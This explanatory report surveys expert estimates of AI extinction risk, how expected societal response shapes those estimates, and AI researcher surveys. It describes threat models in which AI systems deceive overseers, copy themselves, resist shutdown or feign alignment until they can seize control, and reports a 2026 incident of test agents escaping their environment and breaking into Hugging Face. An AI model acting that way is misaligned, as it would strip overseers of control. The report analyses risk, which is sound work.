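# Expert estimates of AI extinction risk and confidence in humanity's response

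## The question and the terms it needs

Researchers who build or study artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how likely it is to cause human extinction. Many of them state their view as a probability, which people in the field call p(doom), and these probabilities range from almost zero to almost 100%. They disagree partly about the technology and partly about how people will respond to it. A forecaster who expects governments, companies and researchers to notice the danger and deal with it will give a lower probability than one who does not, even if both consider the technology equally dangerous.

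The argument reached a mass audience in September 2026. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused both firms of "gambling with our lives". He wrote on X that AI's own developers sincerely think it "could kill us all" before the decade is out. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend), replied that Coxon was right. According to extracts in Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*, Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability), but he considered the risk from present models low.

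Support came quickly from outside the company. Geoffrey Hinton, who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on machine learning, told the BBC's Newsnight on 9 September that 10% seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", as NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026) reported. In the same interview, he called it "very foolish" to assume a risk as low as 1% and said nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate, according to NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, had long expected AI to advance fairly gradually and become safe along the way. He now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026).

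Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, gave a far lower estimate in 2024, putting the risk below 0.01%, and he has not changed his view since. In May 2026 he called extinction fears wrong and "extremely destructive", according to Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026), and on 1 October Fortune ran an interview with him under a headline about his "zero concerns". The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, calls predictions that AI will soon kill everyone irresponsible. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry, thinks that Coxon exaggerates what AI is likely to do soon but finds the account of dangerous thinking inside the companies plausible, according to Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus*.

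Some listeners suspected a sales pitch. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds* reports that Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations on AI, said part of the messaging could be "PR and marketing", because Anthropic and OpenAI were both approaching a stock market listing. The timing makes the suspicion somewhat more plausible, but it does not explain why Bengio, Christiano and several others published numbers of 10% or more in 2023, well before either listing was near. If Anyone Builds It's *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website of a book that warns against building superintelligence, includes their statements.

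### How AI could cause extinction or disempowerment

The fear is mostly about future systems. Companies train AI systems to reach goals, and nobody yet knows how to ensure that a system much smarter than its makers has the goals they intended. Staying switched on helps with almost any goal, so a capable system with the wrong goals might deceive its overseers, copy itself to other computers and resist a shutdown. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* lists these dangers alongside the more familiar one of people using powerful AI to design biological weapons or cripple infrastructure. A system would not need a body to do great harm. Hinton told the BBC that it could cause chaos just by talking to people, and could also design viruses or mount cyberattacks. Many researchers worry most about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems,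 faster and faster, until people can no longer understand or contain the process. People might survive and still permanently lose any real say over their future. Most expert surveys therefore ask about "extinction or disempowerment", which covers human extinction and any similarly permanent and severe loss of human control.

### Domain experts, forecasters and the public

The debate includes two kinds of non-expert who have little in common. People often group them together when they summarize the debate by saying that experts are worried and non-experts are optimistic.

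Domain experts are people who work professionally on AI or on the risk in question. Hinton, Hubinger and LeCun all qualify, yet their estimates differ, so expertise alone does not settle the matter. Talking Points Memo, following Marcus, objects that most of the AI insiders who fear extinction know very little about the fields from which they expect the catastrophe to come. The objection applies to politics as well as to biology and nuclear command. An estimate of extinction risk also depends on how legislatures, regulators and rival states behave under threat, and years of training language models teach a person little about that.

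Generalist forecasters make predictions on many subjects and track their accuracy. The best of them, called superforecasters, have a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts but are usually not AI experts. In forecasting tournaments, they tend to give lower risk estimates than domain experts, often because they expect societies to react. Their record is good evidence of skill, but they earned it on questions that resolved within months or a few years, unlike the question of human extinction.

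The general public has neither credential and may not be optimistic either. Axios observed that Americans were already souring on AI over jobs, power bills and data centres long before extinction entered the mainstream conversation, and Coxon's post drew more than 110 million views. People can dislike data centres without expecting extinction, and they can worry about AI while trusting the authorities to cope. Still, "non-experts are optimistic" describes the forecasters better than the public, and opinion polls show how far the public departs from it.

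### What confidence in the response consists of

Here, "the response" means everything that governments, companies, researchers and the public do to reduce the risk from AI. A response is adequate if it is large enough, early enough and well enough targeted to make the risk low. To be confident in the response, a person must believe all three of the following: that societies will pay attention to the danger, that they will act in time, and that the action will work. Someone who gives each belief a 90% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give all three together only about 73%.

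Public statements from 2026 show how easily someone can hold one of these beliefs without the others. Hinton expects the risk to get attention. He told the BBC that countries will eventually cooperate because they all have the same interest in keeping AI from replacing humans, but he questioned whether they would act in time, according to 凤凰网's Chinese report *AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近，10%概率灭掉人类不是危言耸听* (2026). He was gloomier on Channel 4 News, where he suggested that people might come to their senses only after an AI disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, according to *Кръстникът на съвременния AI* in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa. Yet he told the Guardian, "My gut is that we're still in control," as quoted in TechRadar's *It might be that we would have been better off never developing*, and he thought that a big effort might well come and might well succeed.

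Coxon's view is similarly split. He is hopeful about coordination between American AI companies, but he does not believe that the world is on track to prevent a global race. His hope comes from an incident in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their closed environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. He thinks the incident made agreements on the pace of development more viable. OpenAI called it a warning shot, according to Dnes.bg's *Кръстникът на ИИ отново предупреждава*. A warning shot is a visible but limited harm, or a near miss, that reveals a larger danger.

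His description of Anthropic suggests that getting people to respond well to the risk is harder than getting their attention. He wrote that the company's staff understand the stakes well but race anyway because they believe no one else will act responsibly. If he is right, low confidence in other people's response is one of the causes of the race. Hubinger says that Anthropic is trying its best but still lacks a plan that would work for superintelligence.

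LeCun drew the opposite lesson from the same July incident. *Yann LeCun contro il CEO di Anthropic Dario Amodei* (De Agostini, 2026) summarises his Fortune interview, in which he said that the agents had done exactly what their operators asked, that the closed environments were full of holes, and that such incidents are totally preventable. He treats most of the risk as technical and organisational faults that competent people can fix. But he also said that several AI companies do not understand cybersecurity well enough, so his remarks support the belief that action can work more than the belief that it will come in time.

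Some low estimates rest on doubts about the technology rather than confidence in humanity's response. Klainerman is calm because he sees no evidence that AI can keep improving itself without people. By contrast, the developer of 15.ai, a speech-synthesis website, wrote on X on 10 September 2026 that his own figure for extinction by 2100 was below 1% because he expected humanity always to find ways to intervene. The record of how societies dealt with earlier dangers could change the developer's estimate but not Klainerman's.

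### How to read the numbers

These probabilities are judgments, not measurements. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, complained that Hinton's often-quoted range of 10–20% was not based on science or research. Hinton answered that he uses the number only to convey that the risk is serious, and that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing; the Bengali-language newspaper Ajker Patrika reported the exchange. Axios noted that people inside an AI company can use 10% as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about something without precedent. Some experts are open about that uncertainty, including Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, who answered in 2011 with "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%". The difference between one person's 10% and another's 15% therefore means little.

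The differences in what people are estimating matter more. The following statements all circulate as estimates of p(doom).

| Person and year | Figure | Outcome | Period or condition | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, 2026 | more than 10% | AI kills all humans | within the next decade | Hindustan Times |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, 2025 | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | none stated | Axios |
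| Geoffrey Hinton, 2024 | more than 50% | the "existential threat" | none stated | If Anyone Builds It |
| Emad Mostaque, founder of Stability AI, 2024 | 50% | AI systems wipe everyone out | no time limit; "especially given the approach we are taking" | If Anyone Builds It |
| Paul Christiano, 2023 | 20% | most humans die | within 10 years of building AI that makes human labour obsolete | If Anyone Builds It |
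| Paul Christiano, 2023 | 46% | humanity has irreversibly damaged its future | the same | If Anyone Builds It |

Christiano's estimate more than doubles when it covers a ruined future as well as mass death. He also assumes that someone builds very powerful AI, whereas Hubinger has to allow for the chance that nobody does within the decade. Comparing their figures therefore can't show which of them is more alarmed.

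The most important distinction is between conditional and all-things-considered estimates. A conditional estimate assumes that something is the case, while an all-things-considered estimate includes whatever response the forecaster expects. For example, a doctor may give a patient a 40% chance of a heart attack if he keeps smoking, but 15% overall, because she thinks he will probably stop.

Several of the best-known warnings about AI are conditional, and leaving out the condition turns a warning about one course of action into a forecast of what will happen. Coxon told the New York City Council on 5 October that humanity would probably lose control of AI, and might die out, if the industry stayed on its current path; Boursorama's *Intelligence artificielle* (2026) reported the hearing. In the same testimony he asked the companies to slow down, which would make little sense if he thought the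 path was fixed. Christiano wrote in September that he expects a permanent loss of control if people build superintelligence "without more robust alignment", but he did not estimate how likely they are to do so. Mostaque's 50% is only partly conditional. His words "especially given the approach we are taking right now" imply that a different approach would lower the number, but he does not say to what. All three point to the present course of development, of which weak regulation is one part, and none names the absence of regulation as the condition.

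*If Anyone Builds It* makes the same objection to p(doom) in general. A single probability doesn't show which response its author assumes, so it doesn't distinguish someone who thinks the world cannot prevent a catastrophe from someone who thinks it can but will not. If most pessimists hold the second view and everyone assumes they hold the first, their estimates could discourage the effort that would have helped.

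Forecasters also use "all-things-considered" for an estimate that takes other people's opinions into account. Hinton's own impression, for example, is more than 50%, but his estimate is 10–20% after he gives weight to colleagues who worry less. In this report, the term always refers to the expected response.

A group of estimates can be summarised by its median, which is the middle answer, or its mean, which is the sum of the answers divided by their number. If five researchers answer 1%, 2%, 5%, 12% and 50%, the median is 5% and the mean is 14%. The median better reflects the typical respondent because a few very high answers can pull the mean far upwards, as they do in surveys of AI researchers.

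Forecasters who want a better basis than personal impressions look at past cases. A reference class is the set of past cases similar enough to the present one to learn from, and a base rate is the share of those cases in which an outcome occurred. If 4 out of 200 bridges of one design have collapsed, the 200 bridges are the reference class and 2% is the base rate.

Choosing the reference class is difficult. Klainerman compares self-improving AI with the attempt to make living cells from ordinary chemicals. Biologists have worked on this for about seventy years and have made many of the components, but no one has got them to sustain one another. By that comparison, an AI that improves itself without human help looks remote. Hubinger looks instead at the recent record of AI research and reports that self-improvement is coming faster than Anthropic expected, though his remark does not show that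 the process can run without people. Hinton rejects any such comparison for AI, arguing that humans have never before created beings that may soon be smarter than they are. His objection applies less to the study of humanity's response, because societies have faced unfamiliar dangers many times, from nuclear weapons to new diseases. The record shows when they noticed, how long they took to act and whether the action worked.

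## How the expected response enters an estimate of extinction risk

An all-things-considered estimate combines a judgment about AI with a judgment about people. A short formula separates them:

P(E) = P(D) × [r × a + (1 − r) × b]

P(E) is the probability of extinction, and P(D) is the probability that someone builds AI able to cause it. If such AI is built, r is the chance of an adequate response, a is the risk of extinction with that response, and b is the risk without it. The part in square brackets is an average of a and b, weighted by how likely each situation is.

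The estimate can depend heavily on r, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose there is a 50% chance that someone builds such AI, and that the risk of extinction is then 2% with an adequate response and 30% without one. A forecaster who is 90% confident in the response gets 0.5 × (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.30), or 2.4%. A forecaster who is only 50% confident gets 8%, more than three times as much, even though both make the same assumptions about the technology.

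A third forecaster also has only 50% confidence in the response but considers AI less dangerous, with a 7.6% risk if the response is inadequate. His total is also 2.4%, so a reader who sees only the totals cannot distinguish him from the first forecaster. The last column below shows each forecaster's estimate if the response were certain to be inadequate.

| Forecaster (invented) | Chance of an adequate response (r) | Risk without it (b) | Total | Total if the response is inadequate |
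|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90% | 30% | 2.4% | 15% |
| Second | 50% | 30% | 8% | 15% |
| Third | 50% | 7.6% | 2.4% | 3.8% |

People sometimes cite a low estimate as a reason not to act, but this is a weaker reason when the estimate is low because the forecaster expects action. If governments and companies read the first forecaster's 2.4% and did nothing, the risk by her own reckoning would be 15%. The argument works better with the third forecaster, whose total would rise only to 3.8%. Anyone who cites a low estimate as a reason for inaction therefore has to find out how much it depends on expected action.

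A low total does not make further effort pointless either. With the first forecaster's numbers, each percentage point added to r lowers the total by 0.14 points, whether r is at 50% or 90%, though the last few points may be harder to gain.

The formula treats a response as either adequate or inadequate, but real responses come in degrees. It also holds P(D) fixed, although a ban on the most powerful systems would work mainly by making it less likely that anyone builds them.

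### Whether leaders will act

Forecasters need some basis for their value of r. Luke Muehlhauser looked for one in *Will the world's elites navigate the creation of AI just fine?* (2013), written when he led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. He asked whether elites, meaning the world's most powerful decision-makers, would manage the arrival of human-level AI without the special efforts that he and other worried researchers thought necessary.

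He set out a hopeful argument, which he did not accept himself, and credited its basic structure to the researcher Carl Shulman. It has three premises:

1. Visible signs will probably come before human-level AI. New ideas in AI usually need years of small improvements, and performance in fields such as vision, speech and games has mostly risen smoothly. Researchers could also chart how well AI systems improve themselves.
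2. If elites see the signs, they will probably take safety measures. They have acted on the risk from asteroids and put large resources into climate change. With AI their own lives are at stake, and information becomes more widely available over time.
3. If they take safety measures, things will go well. Leaders can find good experts by simple means, such as looking for Nobel Prizes. Early AI systems can help to solve safety problems, and rivals can overcome an arms race.

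Muehlhauser doubted all three. He saw a more than 10% chance that AI would arrive without visible signs. He thought elites often fail to act despite plenty of warning, and he expected their safety measures to be insufficient. In a follow-up post, *Elites and AI* (2013), he answered his own question with "probably not".

The first premise has held up best. By the summer of 2026, OpenAI was calling its own agents' break-in at Hugging Face a warning shot. A sudden jump in ability could still leave little time to react, but most disagreement is now about the other two premises.

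Several people who replied in 2013 were more hopeful than Muehlhauser. Jonah Sinick, a former researcher at the charity evaluator GiveWell, noted that the world had more than 10,000 nuclear weapons and had used only two. In comments reproduced in *Elites and AI*, he also said he believed that powerful people tend to be the most rational and would become more so. Another commenter under Muehlhauser's first post thought AI had an advantage over climate change because the public already knew the idea of dangerous AI.

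Some critics of the nuclear example listed close calls, including false alarms in early warning systems. Others raised survivorship bias. People can look back only on a history that they survived, so the danger may seem smaller than it was. One participant answered that even an all-out nuclear war would probably have left more than half of humanity alive, which would make this bias small. That is a fair answer to the point about survivorship, but it doesn't address the close calls. Sinick accepted that they had happened and claimed only that things had turned out better than he would have guessed.

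The appeal to self-interest is also weaker than it looks. One critic of Muehlhauser's second premise observed that a cautious developer alone loses money or the credit for publishing first, while everyone shares the danger. Climate policy has the same problem. The critic added, citing a colleague who rode motorcycles, that people do not automatically change their behaviour when they learn that something might kill them.

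Sinick noted that he was arguing that humanity would respond about as well as it could, and was not claiming that the risk was low. People might correctly conclude that AI would almost certainly kill them, pass laws against building it, and see those laws fail at some point in the next 10,000 years. A person can therefore be very confident that people will act sensibly and still give r a low value.

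### Sleepwalk bias

In *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* (2016), the philosopher Stefan Schubert argued that people who predict disasters often underestimate how far others will go to avoid them, which amounts to setting r too low. He called this sleepwalk bias because these forecasters imagine a society sleepwalking into disaster. His examples include Karl Marx's prediction that the ruling classes would fail to avert a bloody revolution, forecasts of environmental disaster and exhausted resources, and the fear that computers would fail at the start of 2000.

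Schubert suggested two causes. The first is that extending a trend takes less mental effort than working out how people will try to stop it. The second is that people confuse predictions, which are all-things-considered estimates, with warnings, which are conditional on nobody taking appropriate action. In the formula, a forecaster sets r to zero for a warning and to the value she actually expects for a prediction. With the first set of invented numbers, the warning is 15% and the prediction is 2.4%. Speakers switch between the two, and 15% is far too pessimistic if a listener takes it as a prediction.

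He called the bias a "pro tanto" reason to worry less, meaning that it supports that conclusion without settling it. People who study extinction risk might share the bias, but they have thought about the subject for a long time and might have corrected for it, or even overcorrected.

Commenters on Schubert's post gave counterexamples. In July 1914, diplomats had more than a month to prevent a world war and failed. Others cited were Germany's invasion of the Soviet Union in 1941, the half-empty lifeboats of the Titanic and the financial crisis of 2008. Schubert replied that he had never denied that people sleepwalk into disasters, only claimed that they do so less often than others expect. July 1914 counts against that claim only if observers at the time expected the diplomats to succeed, and a single case cannot show whether people underestimate or overestimate the response more often. Another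 reader noted that a real test would need a representative sample of past warnings, which is hard to assemble. Schubert offered only a handful of examples, so his claim remains a plausible hypothesis.

In response to the comments, he listed conditions that make sleepwalking more likely:

- The disaster arrives too fast for people to react.
- People cannot easily observe it, or cannot tell whether it will happen at all.
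- Voters have more immediate concerns.
- Conflict gets in the way, or free-riding, where each party leaves the cost to the others.
- The problem turns out to be technically harder than people first thought.

AI could meet all of these conditions except perhaps the third, since public attention rose sharply in 2026. Schubert named human-level AI as a possible example of the second. He also suspected that forecasters vary their expectations too little between cases, so they sometimes underestimate sleepwalking even if they overestimate it on average. AI may be a case where they underestimate it.

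Scott Adams, the creator of the comic strip Dilbert, made the much stronger claim that humanity always finds a way to avoid a disaster it can see coming slowly. His examples of this "Law of Slow-Moving Disasters" were the famine that Thomas Malthus feared, nuclear war, the end of oil and the American national debt. In an interview reported in *Review of Scott Adams' "How to Fail at Almost Everything and Still Win Big"*, he applied the law to the Singularity, the point at which AI overtakes human intelligence and change becomes extremely rapid. He considered the Singularity very probable and expected it to turn out all right.

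Schubert distanced himself from this. Adams predicts the final outcome in every case, whereas Schubert offers one reason for less pessimism and allows that stronger reasons may outweigh it. Adams's examples are also mixed evidence. One reader asked how many of them had really threatened disaster. If the danger was small from the start, the failed prediction shows that b was low but is not evidence about r. Another reader observed that the Cold War ended because the Soviet Union unexpectedly collapsed, not because people foresaw a disaster and fixed it.

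Commenters on the review also named counterexamples to the law (tobacco, overfishing and the Atlantic slave trade), though they argued about what counts as fixing a problem in time. A report on slow threats by the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Adams. It said that slow problems seldom move people to act even after attracting attention, partly because the human brain did not evolve to respond to large, gradual threats. Slowness gives people more time to act but less sense of urgency, so it does not guarantee a good response.

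### When a forecast changes the response

A forecast can also change the response it predicts. Most forecasts have no such effect. As *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* points out, predicting when the sun will swallow the Earth does not change how fast the sun burns its hydrogen. But people build dikes when they expect floods, and if the dikes hold, the forecast looks wrong.

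The earlier numbers can illustrate this with one more invented assumption. Suppose forecasters announce a risk p, and the chance of an adequate response is r = 0.3 + 5p. That chance is 30% if the announced risk is zero, and it rises by five percentage points for each percentage point of announced risk. With P(D), a and b as before, the actual risk is 10.8% minus 0.7 times the announced risk.

A forecaster who ignores her own influence would calculate 10.8%. Once she announces it, r rises to 84% and the actual risk falls to 3.2%, so her estimate is too high and she looks like an alarmist. Her colleague, who trusts people to respond, announces 2.4%. This brings r to only 42%, which leaves the actual risk at 9.1%, so his estimate is too low. Only an announcement of about 6.4% matches the risk that results from it, because it brings r to about 62%, and the formula then gives 6.4%.

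Mathematicians call such a number a fixed point. A reader of *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* explained that one must exist whenever the actual probability changes smoothly with the announced one, so an accurate forecast is possible in principle. It may be impossible if the forecaster must answer yes or no, or if someone sets out to prove her wrong.

In practice, nobody knows how strongly the public will react. A forecaster could try to correct her estimate step by step. In the example, she would announce 10.8%, then 3.2%, then 8.5%, then 4.8%, and slowly approach 6.4%. If each point of announced risk added more than about seven points to r, her announcements would move further from 6.4% instead. Humanity also cannot rerun the arrival of powerful AI to check which announcement was right.

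The same article recommends conditional estimates because they avoid this difficulty. In the example, the risk is 1% with an adequate response and 15% without one, whatever anyone announces. Decision-makers can also see from these two numbers, but not from a single total, how much they can reduce the risk.

Conditional estimates may be less persuasive, though. Schubert noted that everyone knows some action will follow, so a warning about what happens without action may leave people unmoved. A high unconditional prediction frightens them more, and he suggested that this may be why people predict disasters. But forecasters who do this risk their credibility. In an interview that the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah summarised in his newsletter, the economist Robin Hanson feared that the many "fans" of AI safety would confidently predict doom, and that people would stop believing arguments about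 AI risk when no doom came. A successful response could also damage forecasters' credibility, because people can easily mistake an averted disaster for a false alarm.

#### The complacency problem

Confidence in the response can also weaken the response. Sinick reasoned in a comment on Muehlhauser's post that if people will by default do about as well as anyone could hope, extra effort cannot reduce the risk by much. That may be sensible advice for one person choosing a career, but if officials, company heads and donors all reason this way and rely on each other, fewer of them will do the work that justified the confidence. One commenter on the review of Adams's book wanted to refute Adams's law for this reason, before it became popular enough to make people complacent about threats to civilisation.

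Confidence does not have to have this effect. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* gives the example of the footballer Mohamed Salah, who kept trying to score even though forecasters expected Liverpool to win, because he knew their forecast depended on his goals. A regulator who knows that a low estimate depends on her work has the same reason to carry on. The danger comes from people who read the estimate as a statement about AI alone, or who assume that someone else will make the necessary effort. Schubert acknowledged this risk in his own argument, writing that it would be dangerous to relax because of sleepwalk bias and that optimistic predictions may defeat themselves just as pessimistic ones do.

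### Whether a large response would work

Even a determined response might fail. MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that nobody knows how to build superintelligence safely and that governments should stop anyone from trying. Yudkowsky held a similar view long before. According to *Elites and AI*, when someone asked him in 2009 which political or competitive system would make a world of many rival AIs safer than a single carefully designed one, he answered "None" and compared the question to asking how to move your legs to walk faster than a jet plane.

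MIRI's pessimism rests largely on the limits of trial and error. An AI system whose goal is to do the right thing and one that is waiting for a chance to seize control may behave identically until the chance comes. As Shah summarised MIRI's expectation, developers could therefore test a system, fix every fault they find and still have a solution that only appears to work. They may also have little time, since AI with human-level generality would probably lead quickly to superintelligence, according to *The Problem*, an essay on its danger.

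In a comment on Muehlhauser's post, the cryptographer Wei Dai added a reason to distrust early success. He argued that people can control AI systems up to roughly human level with rewards, punishments, trade and laws, but that these methods will stop working on much more intelligent systems. Years without a serious accident could persuade leaders that they had solved the problem, and they would then invest more in making AI powerful and less in the harder methods of control. By the time they noticed their mistake, he thought, a crash programme might come too late, because the remaining problems were philosophical and too few people had the talent to solve them quickly. If he is right, a good safety record with today's systems is weak evidence about r.

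Another commenter in the same discussion compared three older problems. Governments could ban CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, because a ban was cheap. They know how to cut carbon dioxide emissions but find the cost hard to accept. Everyone wants a solution to computer hacking, but nobody has one. The pessimists think AI resembles hacking in this respect, and if so, public concern and political will are not enough.

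The formula can express this by splitting r into the probability that societies make a large effort and the probability that the effort succeeds. Suppose a forecaster is 90% sure that societies will make a large effort but gives that effort only a 50% chance of success. Her r is then 45%, and the total is 8.7% if the other invented numbers stay the same. That is more than three times the first forecaster's estimate, although both are equally confident that societies will make that effort.

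The main dispute is still over how hard the technical problem is. According to Shah, the AI researcher Adam Gleave thought there was about a 10% chance that it is as hard as a caricature of MIRI's view would suggest. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano* (2019), Christiano saw at least a one-in-three chance that researchers would solve it on paper in advance. Even if nobody can solve it, a response could succeed by preventing anyone from building the dangerous systems. Christiano thought clear proof of the difficulty would make this easier by giving people a strong reason to hold back.

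### Whether developers will fix problems by default

Some researchers expect an adequate response to come largely from ordinary incentives. In 2019 AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, interviewed several who were relatively hopeful, including Shah and Christiano. The group chose them for their optimism, so the interviews are useful for understanding their reasoning but not for judging how common the view was.

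Shah put the chance that AI would not cause an existential catastrophe at around 90%, even without further work by longtermists, people who give great weight to the distant future and who did much of the early work on AI risk. His main reason was that developers will see problems in advance and solve them, because nobody wants to build AI that works against its makers. The summary in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* describes the figure as an extremely rough guess about extinction caused by AI systems acting against humans, before he took other researchers' opinions into account. The estimate leaves out longtermists' further work but includes everything that ordinary developers would do anyway, so it cannot be used to measure b.

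*Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism* (Bergal, 2019) also reports that Shah's optimism depended on gradual progress. He put the chance of doom at 70% if AI made a sudden leap, though he was far less sure of that number. If the two estimates refer to the same outcome, he must have put the chance of a sudden leap at no more than about one in seven. He expected researchers to solve the underlying problems, and thought pessimists would probably disagree, expecting temporary patches that would fail on more powerful systems.

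Competition is another reason to doubt that developers will be careful. *Elites and AI* quotes the economist James Miller, who imagined the American and Chinese militaries each choosing to develop superhuman AI slowly or quickly. Each might prefer that both go slowly but be tempted to hurry, either to win outright or to avoid losing to a rival that hurries. Shah reached the opposite conclusion because he thought hurrying a little would bring only a little more power while raising the risk of extinction for everyone.

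The choice between them depends on the size of the prize. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that racing raises a company's chance of leading by five percentage points and the risk of extinction by two. Racing is then a bad trade for anyone who values survival more than 2.5 times as much as leading. If racing instead raised the chance of leading by fifty points, it would be a bad trade only for those who value survival more than 25 times as much. Shah accepted that a larger prize would worry him more. He also said he would be more worried if powerful AI arrived while people still disagreed about whether the risk was real, as they plainly do in 2026. Coxon's account of the race at Anthropic is further evidence against expecting caution by default, though it comes from one former employee.

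Fixing problems may also be harder in practice than the argument implies, even for developers who want to fix them. Shah now leads work at Google DeepMind on the safety and alignment of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most tasks. In a 2026 interview with Wiblin, he said that Google's Gemini model has to satisfy perhaps a hundred constraints at once, and that a change meant to improve one of them, such as safety, has unexpected effects on others.

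Christiano reasoned slightly differently in 2019, telling AI Impacts that humanity had several "saving throws" against disaster, a term from role-playing games for a last chance to escape harm. There might be no serious problem at all. If there was one, developers might cope simply by trying, researchers might solve it in theory first, or people might decline to build AI that would destroy what they value. If four such chances each failed half the time, independently, all four would fail about 6% of the time. But he acknowledged that they are linked, since a society too incompetent to solve the problem is also more likely to fail at coordination. If they always failed together, the chance of all four failing would be 50%.

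He estimated that failed alignment would reduce the expected value of the future by about 10%, a number he said he had made up. This measure is narrower than most estimates of p(doom) because it leaves out other dangers from AI, such as misuse. He also thought the number should be higher if AI came soon.

Few people worried about AI risk in 2019, and Christiano and MIRI drew different conclusions from this. MIRI believed that the case for worry was already strong, which suggested that people who were calm then would not respond later either. Christiano thought that the evidence was still weak, so people might reasonably become worried once it improved (Bergal, 2019, *Paul Christiano on the safety of future AI systems*). How much the alarm of 2026 should raise an estimate of r therefore depends partly on who was right about the evidence in 2019.

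By September 2026, Christiano sounded much more worried. He warned of a loss of control and wrote that "most people could die", according to Semafor. His public statements don't show whether he has lost some confidence in the response or simply thinks that dangerous AI is closer, which would raise P(D) for the coming years and leave less time for his saving throws to work. In the same announcement, he said he was joining the safety team of OpenAI's nonprofit to reduce the risk, so he evidently still thinks effort can make a difference.

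## Surveys of AI researchers and safety specialists

AI Impacts, which also interviewed hopeful researchers such as Shah and Christiano, runs a large survey of people who publish AI research. Many claims about what "AI researchers" think of extinction come from this survey. Other surveys have covered different groups or used different questions. In one, 272 experts rated the same dangers with and without measures to reduce them, which separates their views of the technology from their views of the response better than a single probability can.

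### The AI Impacts series

Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, has run the survey four times. Each time she invited researchers with papers in leading AI conferences and journals, drawing on two venues at first and six since 2023. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, which AI Impacts published in September 2026, covers the fourth round, held in December 2024. According to the Hungarian business site Portfolio, the group sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 responses, or about 10%. After it removed people it had invited by mistake, 1,580 remained.

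The main question is how probable it is that "future AI advances" will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In 2024 the median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for the same question a year earlier.

| Survey year | Respondents | Median for extinction or disempowerment | Year by which machines have a 50% chance of outdoing people at every task |
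|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 5% (asked as "extremely bad" outcomes) | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 5% | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 5% | 2047 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 |

The median doubled in a year, but opinion probably moved much less. People tend to answer such questions with round numbers like 1%, 5% or 10%, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few respondents change their minds. AI Impacts reported that between a third and a half of respondents gave 10% or more in 2023, depending on the question. In 2024, 51% did. The mean, which is less sensitive to rounding, rose by only about two percentage points.

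Survey respondents now expect very capable AI sooner than they did in 2016. The typical respondent then thought it would take 45 years for machines to have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people. By the end of 2024, the estimate had fallen to 18 years. A forecaster who accepts that estimate has to assume that humanity will also respond faster. However, the estimate depends heavily on the wording of the question. When AI Impacts asked in 2024 when machines could take over every occupation, the answer was 2098, and its researchers do not fully understand why the two dates are so far apart.

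Respondents who give high estimates of extinction risk can still be optimistic about AI overall. In 2023, 68% thought good outcomes from human-level AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of them still put at least a 5% probability on an extremely bad outcome. The first survey, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), found a similar pattern, with median probabilities of 20% for an extremely good long-run outcome and 5% for an extremely bad one.

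Respondents agree more about the need for safety research than about how fast AI should be developed. In 2024, 72% wanted more research on AI safety. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), an earlier survey of machine-learning researchers, found that 68% wanted safety to have a higher priority, up from 47% in the 2016 AI Impacts survey. The 2021 survey described safety broadly, as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend, so a researcher could support it without fearing extinction.

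AI Impacts asked respondents which speed of global AI development over the next five years would make them most optimistic. In 2024, 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. The share choosing "much slower" rose from 5% to 9%. These researchers strongly support funding safety research but don't agree on whether to slow AI down.

All of these answers predate the events of 2026. The news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026, and nearly 40% wanted the development of the most advanced systems to slow, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. The margin of error is about ten percentage points, which is too large to show that support for slowing down has grown from 34% in 2024. About 30% found it very plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and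 another 33% found it somewhat plausible. Almost half expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a survey in which more than half of researchers favoured slowing or stopping development. That figure is not directly comparable with the other two because it includes people who want development to stop.

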